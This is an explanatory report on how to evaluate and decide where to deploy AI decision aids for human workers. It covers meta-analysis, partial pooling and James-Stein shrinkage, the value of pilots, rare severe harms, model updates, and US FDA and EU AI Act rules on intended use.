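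The formula also assumes that true effects follow a bell curve, which the office's five effects hardly do. Higgins and colleagues note that without any assumption about the shape, one can say only that at least 95% of effects lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the average. With a τ of 0.81, this gives a range for g of about −3.1 to 4.2, which is too wide to be useful.

### Combining a pilot with results from other tasks

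Suppose the office has never tested its aid on forged invoices. Studies of the same aid on many other clerical tasks put its average effect at +3 points, with a standard deviation of 10 points between tasks. If the office has no reason to expect a larger or smaller effect on invoices than on those tasks, its best estimate for invoices is +3 points.

A random-effects meta-analysis, which allows true effects to differ, can also give the probability that a treatment will work in a future setting (*Random effects meta‐analysis*). Here, zero is 0.3 standard deviations below the average effect, so if effects follow a normal distribution, the aid has about a 38% chance of doing harm on a new task.

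The office then runs a small pilot on invoices, and accuracy falls by 15 points. With the variation between clerks and cases assumed earlier, the standard error is about 8 points if about 25 clerks each judge a few invoices. The true effect could therefore be much better or worse than −15, and results from other tasks suggest that a loss this large is unusual.

Partial pooling combines the two pieces of evidence, giving more weight to the more precise one:

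estimate = w × pilot result + (1 − w) × average of other tasks

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

SE is now the pilot's standard error. The pilot gets a weight of 100 / (100 + 64) = 0.61, so the estimate is 0.61 × (−15) + 0.39 × 3, or about −8 points. The estimate's standard deviation is √0.61 × 8, or about 6.2 points, which is smaller than both the pilot's standard error of 8 points and the standard deviation of 10 points between tasks. According to Higgins and colleagues, when τ is known and all studies are equally precise, these weights give the smallest expected squared error of any fixed weights.

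The balance shifts as the pilot grows:

| Evidence on forged invoices | Weight on the pilot | Estimate | Standard deviation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | +3.0 | 10.0 | 38% |
| −15 from 4 clerks (standard error 20) | 20% | −0.6 | 8.9 | 53% |
| −15 from 25 clerks (standard error 8) | 61% | −8.0 | 6.2 | 90% |
| −15 from 200 clerks (standard error 2.9) | 92% | −13.6 | 2.8 | Over 99% |

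These calculations assume that the average and the spread between tasks are known. A wrong value for the spread can distort the prediction more than a noisy pilot does. If the office had tested only the four tasks on which the aid helps, it would find an average gain of 7.5 points and estimate a variance between tasks of only about 0.3. Partial pooling would then give the invoice pilot a weight of about 0.5% and predict a gain of 7.4 points, despite the 15-point loss in the pilot. Many statistical programs would do this calculation without a warning. An office with results from only a few tasks should check how much its conclusion changes if it assumes a larger spread.

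Partial pooling also assumes exchangeability, which means that before seeing any results, the office has no reason to expect a larger or smaller effect on invoices than on the other tasks. Higgins and colleagues say this assumption is inappropriate when a known feature of the studies probably matters. If the office suspects that fraud checks are different, it should combine the pilot with results from other fraud checks. In the earlier example with 200 kinds of decision, the overall average of +3 was a poor prediction for every task because it mixed fraud checks with other work.

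### Lower total error, but a worse estimate for the unusual task

Pooling usually makes a set of estimates more accurate overall, but it can make one of them less accurate. Suppose the office runs a pilot with a standard error of 8 points on each of its five tasks, then combines each result with the average of +3 using the weights above. The typical error here is the square root of the average squared error over many repeats of the pilot:

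| Task | True effect | Typical error, pilot alone | Typical error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | +10 | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| Contract clauses | +10 | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| Support tickets | +5 | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| Cost estimates | +5 | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| Forged invoices | −15 | 8.0 | 8.6 |

Pooling reduces the expected total squared error by 42%, from 320 to 184. It lowers the random error in every estimate from 8 points to 4.9, but it also pulls the estimate for invoices about 7 points toward +3 on average. For invoices, this bias adds more to the expected squared error than the smaller random error removes. The effects on the other four tasks are close enough to +3 that the pull does little harm.

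In this example, the office knew the right amount of pooling in advance. In 1961 the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein published a way to choose it from the results themselves. Take k results with normally distributed errors and the same standard error, and move each toward some point chosen beforehand. The weight on each task's own result is

1 − (k − 2) × SE² / S

where S is the sum of the squared distances between the results and that point. With three or more tasks, this always lowers the expected total squared error, whatever the true effects are. With one or two tasks, no method can improve on the separate results for every possible set of true effects. Moving results toward their own average, instead of a point chosen beforehand, requires a slightly different formula and at least four tasks.

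The guarantee holds even if the tasks are unrelated. But the improvement is tiny when the true effects are far from the chosen point, because S is then large and the method barely moves the results. For the office's five tasks and a chosen point of +3, the James-Stein method would lower the expected total by about 22%.

The theorem covers only the total error across tasks, in which an error of 5 points counts the same on every task. An office that mainly wants to know whether the aid harms decisions about invoices gains nothing from better estimates for support tickets. It also cannot tell from a single noisy pilot whether invoices are unusual or the clerks just had bad luck. More invoice data would help with both problems, because pooling changes an estimate less when the pilot is more precise.

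### The gap between the AI and the person

A good predictor of an aid's effect could provide a more relevant starting point than the overall average. The most promising predictor is the gap between the AI's accuracy and the person's when each works alone (the AI's minus the person's). If people follow right and wrong advice at the same rate, the aid changes their accuracy by that rate times the gap. An office can also measure the gap easily by running the AI on old cases with known answers and comparing its accuracy with that of the clerks' original decisions.

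In *AutoAnalysis*, who did better alone was the strongest predictor of the gain over people working alone. AI helped people by a wide margin when it was the stronger of the two, but not when people were stronger. In the 2024 data, AI helped on average in both cases, though more when it was stronger. The 2024 results also show how much variation is left after accounting for this. The last two columns assume a bell curve:

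| Who does better alone | Effect sizes | Average g | Standard deviation of true effects | 95% prediction interval | Chance that a new effect is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 249 | 0.74 | 0.56 | −0.4 to 1.8 | 9% |
| The person | 121 | 0.40 | 0.70 | −1.0 to 1.8 | 28% |

Harm is about three times as likely when the person does better alone than when the AI does, so knowing which does better helps predict the effect on one task. But the spread of effects within each of these two groups is close to the overall 0.63, so most of the variation has other causes.

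Measurement error probably makes the gap between the AI's score and people's look like a better predictor of the aid's effect than it is. Researchers calculate both the gap and the effect by subtracting the score of people working alone. If clerks who would normally get 70% of claims right happen to get 66% during a study, the gap and the effect both look 4 points larger. Errors like this would make the two rise and fall together across studies even if they were unrelated.

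Predictions are also risky when the gap in accuracy between the AI and people is unlike any that researchers have tested. On the four office tasks where the aid helps, the AI is 10 or 20 points more accurate than the clerks, and the effect is half the gap. On invoices the AI is 30 points less accurate, so the same pattern predicts a 15-point loss. That prediction is correct, but only because the invented clerks follow half of the AI's advice on every task. Real people might notice that an AI is unreliable and ignore it. In the experiment on classifying birds, people were 8 points more accurate than the AI, and its advice still raised their accuracy by 9 points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it.

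When the AI is more accurate than people, the combination is likely to do worse than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 data, the average g for this comparison was −0.54 when the AI was stronger and +0.46 when people were stronger. If any answer that people and the AI agree on becomes final, the combination beats the AI alone only if people correct its errors more often than they overrule its right answers. On insurance claims, clerks who side with the AI in half of all disagreements correct its errors on 3.5% of claims but overrule its right answers on 13.5%, so their accuracy is 10 percentage points lower than the AI's alone.

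Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, describe a further problem they call a "dominance trap". From seven clinical case studies, they conclude that a large AI advantage can make people less likely to correct the AI. People would then miss some of the few errors they could have caught. However, Campagner and colleagues also find that people and AI can do better together than either alone, even when people tend to defer to the AI, as long as the two make different mistakes.

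### Why predictors need not be causes

Features that go along with larger or smaller effects across studies are called moderators. Apart from the gap, they have not been consistent predictors of how much AI helps people:

| Feature | 2024 meta-analysis (average g) | *AutoAnalysis* |
|---|---|---|
| The AI explains its output | 0.62 with explanations, 0.65 without | Larger gains with explanations |
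| People and AI do different parts of the task | 0.16 with a division of labor, 0.64 without | Larger gains with a division of labor |
| Participants are online crowdworkers | 0.62 for crowdworkers, 0.66 for others | Smaller gains for crowdworkers |

None of the differences in the 2024 column is statistically significant, and the 0.16 figure comes from only four effect sizes. The change could reflect the move to generative AI, since an explanation from a chatbot may be more useful than a chart of which inputs mattered. It could also reflect other differences between the two sets of studies, or chance. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many moderators in *AutoAnalysis* without correcting for the number of tests and describe the results as exploratory.

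Even a consistent moderator might not cause the difference in effects, because features of studies tend to occur together. Suppose explanations make no difference, and the average effect is 0.74 in studies with a stronger AI and 0.40 in an equal number of studies with a weaker one. If 80% of the studies with the stronger AI include explanations, compared with 20% of those with the weaker one, studies with explanations would show an average effect of 0.67, and studies without them 0.47. Someone comparing these averages could wrongly conclude that explanations add 0.20.

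The gap between the AI and the person has the same problem. In *AutoAnalysis*, the AI's advantage was larger on decision tasks than on creative ones, but the two kinds of task also differ in what people produce and how researchers score it. Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed each moderator separately, so they can't say how much the gap matters among otherwise similar tasks.

An office can use a moderator to predict the effect on a new task without knowing whether the moderator is a cause, provided that the task resembles the ones in the studies. If the office plans to change something, however, it needs to know what causes the effect. Replacing the AI with a more accurate model would widen the gap, but the clerks might gain less if the new model's confidence scores were less reliable indicators of when it is right. Adding explanations because studies with explanations found larger gains could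 waste effort, or could make clerks more willing to defer to the AI, as in the résumé experiment by Chen and colleagues.

Researchers could test the effect of the gap directly by randomly assigning people to AIs of different accuracy for the same task. They would have to repeat the experiment on many tasks to find out whether the result holds for tasks they haven't tested.

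## Deciding where to deploy an aid

An office can measure an aid's effects correctly and still make a bad decision by relying on the wrong effect. Which effect matters depends on whether the office can turn the aid on or off for each task separately or only for all tasks together.

### Matching the evidence to the choice

A company that must give a general assistant either to every employee or to nobody needs to know the average effect across tasks, as does any buyer making one choice for all its work. That average should weight each task by how often the decision comes up and how much harm an error does.

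A hospital that buys software to read chest X-rays, or a court that adopts a bail formula, will use the aid for one task, so it needs to know the fixed-task effect. In Dane County, showing the judge the risk score did not detectably change the rate of wrong bail decisions. A large average gain across other legal tasks would not have been a reason to keep the score.

An organization that can switch the aid on for some tasks and off for others needs both estimates for individual tasks and the average across tasks. Where it has measured the aid's effect on a task well, it can act on that estimate. For a task it hasn't tested, the average effect across similar tasks is the best starting guess.

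### Three policies for the office

Suppose the office makes 100 decisions on each of its five tasks, and every error costs $10. The aid prevents 30 errors on the four tasks where it helps and adds 15 on forged invoices. Now suppose instead that an invoice error costs $100, ten times as much as any other:

| Policy | Average effect, equal costs | Saving | Weighted average effect, costly invoice errors | Saving |
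|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0 | $0 | 0 | $0 |
| Aid on every task | +3 points | $150 | −8.6 points | −$1,200 |
| Aid on every task except invoices | +6 points | $300 | +2.1 points | $300 |

The weighted averages count each invoice decision ten times, so the average for using the aid everywhere is (30 − 10 × 15) / 14 = −8.6. Using the aid everywhere does more harm than good once an invoice error is more than twice as harmful as any other error.

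That threshold assumes that all five tasks come up equally often. If invoice checks make up only 2% of decisions and the other tasks share the rest equally, an invoice error would have to cost about 25 times as much as any other before using the aid everywhere lost money. In general, the value of the aid on task t is

value = n_t × c_t × D_t

where n_t is the number of decisions, c_t is the cost of an error and D_t is the change in accuracy. An all-or-nothing buyer should add up these values and adopt the aid if the total is positive. A buyer who can choose for each task should add up only the positive ones, and that sum can never be smaller than the all-or-nothing total.

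The cost of an error affects whether the aid is worth using across all tasks, but not which tasks it suits. A 15-point loss on invoices is a reason to switch the aid off for invoices whether an error costs $10 or $1,000. If the aid itself costs money, though, the cost of an error can affect which tasks it suits. When an error costs $10, a 5-point gain saves an average of 50 cents per decision. If the aid also costs 50 cents per decision, the office has no financial reason to use it for support tickets or cost estimates.

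Switching the aid off for one task may also be hard to enforce. If clerks still used it for half of the invoices and it did the same harm on those, the average effect with equal costs would be +4.5 points instead of +6.

Where law and policy allow, the office could also let the AI handle some tasks alone. In the invented example, the AI is more accurate than the aided clerks on every task except invoices. If the AI handled the other four tasks and unaided clerks handled invoices, average accuracy would be 82%, compared with 76% if clerks used the aid on those four tasks.

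### When a pilot is worth its cost

To gain the full 6 points, the office has to know which tasks the aid harms. If it ran a pilot with 25 clerks on each task and used partial pooling to decide where to switch the aid on, it could expect to gain about 5.2 points, because random variation in the pilot results would sometimes lead it to make the wrong choice for a task.

A pilot is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. Take a new task on which the office expects a gain of 3 points, with a standard deviation of 10 points between similar tasks. Without a pilot, the office would switch the aid on and expect to gain 3 points. With one, it can switch the aid off if the combined estimate falls below zero. The expected gain is then

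μ × Φ(μ/s) + s × φ(μ/s), with s = τ² / √(τ² + SE²)

Here μ is the effect expected beforehand, τ is the standard deviation of the effect between tasks, and SE is the pilot's standard error. The quantity s is the standard deviation of the combined estimate across possible pilot results. Φ is the cumulative probability under the standard bell curve, and φ is the curve's height.

| Pilot | Standard error | Expected gain in accuracy | Added by the pilot |
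|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.0 points | |
| 4 clerks | 20 | 3.7 points | 0.7 |
| 25 clerks | 8 | 4.8 points | 1.8 |
| 200 clerks | 2.9 | 5.5 points | 2.5 |
| Perfect knowledge | 0 | 5.7 points | 2.7 |

The first 25 clerks add 1.8 percentage points, and the next 175 add only 0.7. If the task involves 5,000 decisions a year and each error costs $100, the 25-clerk pilot is worth about 0.018 × 5,000 × $100 = $9,000 over a year, so it would be a good investment at $4,000. If each error cost $10, it would be worth only $900.

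Pilots are most useful when the office can't predict whether the aid will help or harm. If the expected effect were 0, a pilot with the same 25 clerks would add 3.1 points. If effects varied between tasks by only 1 point instead of 10, the aid would do harm on about one task in 700, and a pilot would add almost nothing.

A company that already plans to introduce an aid in stages can also use the rollout to test it. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run experiments on how access to AI changes human performance. One of them called phased rollouts an underused opportunity, since few companies can give a new tool to everyone at once. If the company randomizes the order in which teams get the aid, the teams still waiting serve as a control group. If the keenest teams go first, the comparison may reflect their enthusiasm or skill instead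 of the aid's effect.

### What each kind of result supports

The next table assumes that each gain is too large to be due to chance:

| Result | Decision it supports | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A gain on one task | Using the aid for that task under similar conditions | The aid may do harm on any other task |
| A gain averaged over hand-picked tasks | Using the aid for that whole set of tasks, if the alternative is no aid | The aid may do harm on some tasks in the set, or on average outside it |
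| A gain averaged over randomly sampled tasks | Using the aid for the whole task population, if the alternative is no aid | Some tasks may have large losses |
| A 95% prediction interval above zero | Using the aid on a new task that resembles the ones studied | The new task may be unlike the others, or one of the few with an effect below the interval |
| A gain on every task tested | Using the aid for those tasks | If researchers drew five tasks at random, the aid could still do harm on up to 45% of all tasks |

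Few aids are likely to have a prediction interval entirely above zero. An aid with an average effect of 3 points would need a standard deviation between tasks below about 1.5 points, even if the average were known exactly.

Readers can also check a claim against the reporting template in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. If they can't rewrite the claim to fit the template, it probably goes beyond the evidence. For example, "Our assistant makes teams 10% better at decisions" would not fit, because it omits which decisions improved and what the assistant was compared with.

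The guidelines also recommend a stricter threshold for new claims about AI's effects, a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. They cite evidence that effects in the social and behavioral sciences are typically less than half as large when researchers repeat the studies. A buyer who reads about a 10-point gain in a single published study might therefore plan for 5 points until someone repeats the study. That evidence doesn't come from studies of decision aids, so the right discount could be larger or smaller.

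### Too many tasks to test

The main argument for relying on averages is that separate tests are slow and often small. Across the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, the median number of participants was 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000. Suppose 55 clerks handle support tickets with the aid and 55 without it, and clerks' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points. Such a study would miss the aid's 5-point gain about a quarter of the time. Repeating it with new people for all 200 kinds of decision on the office's list would take 22,000 participants.

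Those who favor separate tests can reply that the office doesn't have to test every task, and that a test is much more precise when each clerk gets the aid on a random half of the cases. Measuring the average also takes a lot of testing, since the office would need about 90 randomly drawn tasks to have a good chance of detecting its 3-point gain.

People also use general assistants for tasks that nobody listed. A clerk might ask one whether a complaint sounds like a legal threat, or which of two suppliers to call first. The office can't pilot a task it hasn't thought of, so at first it has to rely on results from other tasks. Once the assistant is in use, the office can randomly sample clerks' requests to see what they use it for, then pilot the common or risky uses it had missed.

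### Rare and severe harm

The strongest reason to test tasks separately is that a rare loss can outweigh many gains. Writing in AI Frontiers, the researchers behind Joint Activity Testing object to summarizing an aid's effects as "average performance" because the average can hide rare but catastrophic failures.

Suppose an aid adds 3 points on 199 of the office's 200 decision tasks and subtracts 15 on the other one. If an error on that task is more than about 40 times as harmful as an error on any other, the aid does more harm than good overall. A random sample of ten tasks has a 95% chance of missing the harmful one, and would then show a 3-point gain on every task sampled.

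A defender of averages can blame the sample. If evaluators had put the tasks with the most damaging potential errors in their own stratum and tested all of them, the weighted average would have shown the loss. This is practical because an office can usually tell which errors would be most damaging before it knows where the aid does harm.

High stakes alone do not make harm more likely. If the office has no reason to think the high-stakes task is unusual, its best guess is that the aid helps there too, and the stakes multiply that gain as much as they would multiply a loss. But higher stakes do make a pilot more valuable. A pilot worth $900 on an ordinary task is worth $36,000 on a task where errors cost 40 times as much. A hospital may also regard a death the aid causes as worse than a death it fails to prevent, which would be a reason to leave the aid off until the pilot is finished.

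Separate tests can also miss severe harm. The researchers writing in AI Frontiers acknowledge that no testing before deployment can cover every situation, and that Joint Activity Testing takes more time, money and expertise than testing the AI alone. They also warn that fixing a failure found in a test can introduce new ones. They therefore recommend that evaluations focus on helping people notice and recover from the AI's mistakes.

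They report that every one of their tests revealed significant vulnerabilities. Since they developed the method and apply it to safety-critical work, their results don't show how common such problems are elsewhere. Similarly, one of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed said of studies of criminal misuse that AI may help people along other routes even if it doesn't help them along the one tested.

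### How results go out of date

The model, its users and the alternative to it can all change before the office acts on a result. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 of the 53 experts they approached, in July and August 2025. Most of the 16 worked at US universities and research institutes, and only one came from an AI company. Seven of the experts' 16 studies concerned malicious uses such as attacks with biological agents, but the problems they described also apply to decision aids.

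The model may change without notice. One interviewee was designing a cybersecurity study when a publicly available model began to refuse more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. The comparison between groups can still be fair if such a change affects all participants at the same time, but if some finish before the change and others start after it, the groups may not have used the same aid.

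Suppose each update changes the aid's true effect on claims by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. A trial with 200 clerks estimates the effect with a standard error of 2.9 points. After three updates, that estimate typically differs from the current effect by √(2.9² + 3 × 5²), or about 9 points. A new pilot with 25 clerks would be slightly more accurate.

A pilot is also worth less if its results soon go out of date. If the supplier replaces the model after three months, and the new model's effect is unrelated to the old one's, the pilot's value falls from $9,000 to about $2,300. The office would then lose money by paying $4,000 for it.

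Users also change as they gain experience. One interviewee expected novices to gain little from generative AI at first but more after six months of learning to use it. Another said people often confuse how well users do with AI today and how well they would do a few years after launch. An office signing a two-year contract cares about both, but a short trial measures only the first. Experience could also make the aid less useful, for example if clerks gradually stop checking its advice.

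How well people perform without the aid also changes. If AI features in ordinary office software later raise clerks' accuracy on insurance claims without the aid from 70% to 76%, the aid adds 4 points instead of 10, even though clerks who use it are still 80% accurate. An interviewee compared this shift to the story of the boiling frog, because gradual changes in the baseline can hide large changes in what AI can do.

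Evaluators can rerun an automatic test whenever a new model appears, but a study of people needs new participants each time. The office could therefore first run each new version of the AI on a stored set of 200 old claims with known answers. If many of its verdicts change, the office should repeat the pilot. This check wouldn't detect changes in how clerks use the advice or in what they would do without it, so the office would also need to repeat the pilot from time to time.

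The interviewees also suggested that suppliers keep fixed versions available for the length of a study, and that researchers share standard sets of tasks to reduce costs. Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy decisions should draw on several studies with different designs. That makes sense for a purchase too, provided that the studies are relevant to the buyer's question. For example, five trials on drafting emails would be little evidence of whether an aid helps people with invoices.

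### Intended use in the United States

Regulators mostly classify an aid by what its maker says it is for, so they start from something close to a single task. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device only if it has a medical purpose. Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency looks at a product's intended use, as shown in its labeling, instructions and marketing, rather than its underlying technology. The same language model could therefore be part of a medical device in one product and not in another.

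A 2016 law excludes some medical decision aids from the definition of a device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that law. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), one of the four conditions for this exemption is that the aid is not intended to analyze medical images. An aid that highlights suspicious areas on a scan therefore doesn't qualify.

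According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, most AI devices reached the market through a process called 510(k). The maker has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, including in its intended use and its performance in tests. Because this process compares the device with another device rather than with clinicians working alone, a hospital can't assume from 510(k) clearance that an aid will improve its clinicians' decisions.

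General assistants are hard to fit into this system because people use them for purposes that the maker disclaims. For example, OpenAI markets ChatGPT Health as a health product but says it is not for diagnosis. OpenAI also acknowledges that people routinely asked the original ChatGPT about their health. In discussing this product, the Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health-law center at Harvard, argues that a maker's statement about intended use shouldn't be enough to avoid regulation.

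Generative AI fits more easily when its maker gives it a narrow task. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, in December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc, which the company describes as the first cleared medical software to use language models that talk to patients. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the cleared function as narrow and supervised by clinicians, with a fixed protocol behind the conversation.

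### Intended purpose in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including those for certain listed uses, such as selecting job applicants. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. Regulators look for this purpose in the instructions, advertising and technical documents.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat high-risk uses as part of a general assistant's intended purpose if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. The whole system would then count as high-risk, particularly if such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not prevent this if the provider's advertising promoted the same uses.

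A buyer may also have to meet a provider's obligations if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. This could happen if a company bought a general assistant and repurposed it to screen résumés. A gain averaged over office tasks would be poor evidence for that use, since the average might not include any hiring decisions.

The guidelines are not binding, but Jones Day expects authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). The rules for the listed high-risk uses begin to apply on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Most of the technical standards for meeting the rules are still in development.

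In AI Frontiers, the researchers criticize the Act for requiring human oversight without examining how AI changes overseers' decisions. An overseer who follows misleading advice, as many nurses in their study did, offers little protection.

### Testing an AI as one tests a doctor

The FDA is considering a different approach for devices that can receive almost any question. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* asks for comments and proposes no change in policy. According to Digital Health Insights, the agency thinks methods designed for software with limited inputs and fixed outputs may not suit generative AI. Examiners can't test a doctor on every possible patient either, so they test a range of skills and then supervise the doctor's work.

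Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring such devices to market, summarizes the proposal. A maker would first test the finished device, not just the language model inside it, on up to ten kinds of ability. These include recognizing emergencies, admitting uncertainty and performing consistently for different groups of patients. The required evidence would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice about a poison ivy rash would need less evidence than advice about whether chest pain requires a trip to the emergency department.

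This resembles stratified sampling, with more testing where the stakes are higher. But examiners have long experience of what a doctor who passes can usually do, and much less of what an AI system that passes can do.

The proposal then lists five ways to confirm a device's performance in medical settings:

- running it on past cases
- running it during real care while hiding its output from staff
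- having it interact with actors who play patients
- asking clinicians to judge its work on real cases
- conducting a prospective study, which could be a randomized trial

For an aid that advises clinicians, the first two measure only the AI's performance, because nobody acts on its advice. Clinicians' ratings of the AI's answers don't show how those answers would change other clinicians' decisions. To estimate the fixed-task effect, researchers would need to compare clinicians' decisions with and without the aid, ideally in a randomized trial. According to Innolitics, the FDA says not every device would need a prospective study.

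The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics, which has argued for this since 2024, says a study before launch covers only one version of the model and one group of patients. Monitoring can detect a change in the AI's answers, but it doesn't show what clinicians would have decided without the aid. To keep measuring the aid's effect, a hospital could continue to withhold its advice in a small random share of cases, if this is safe for patients.
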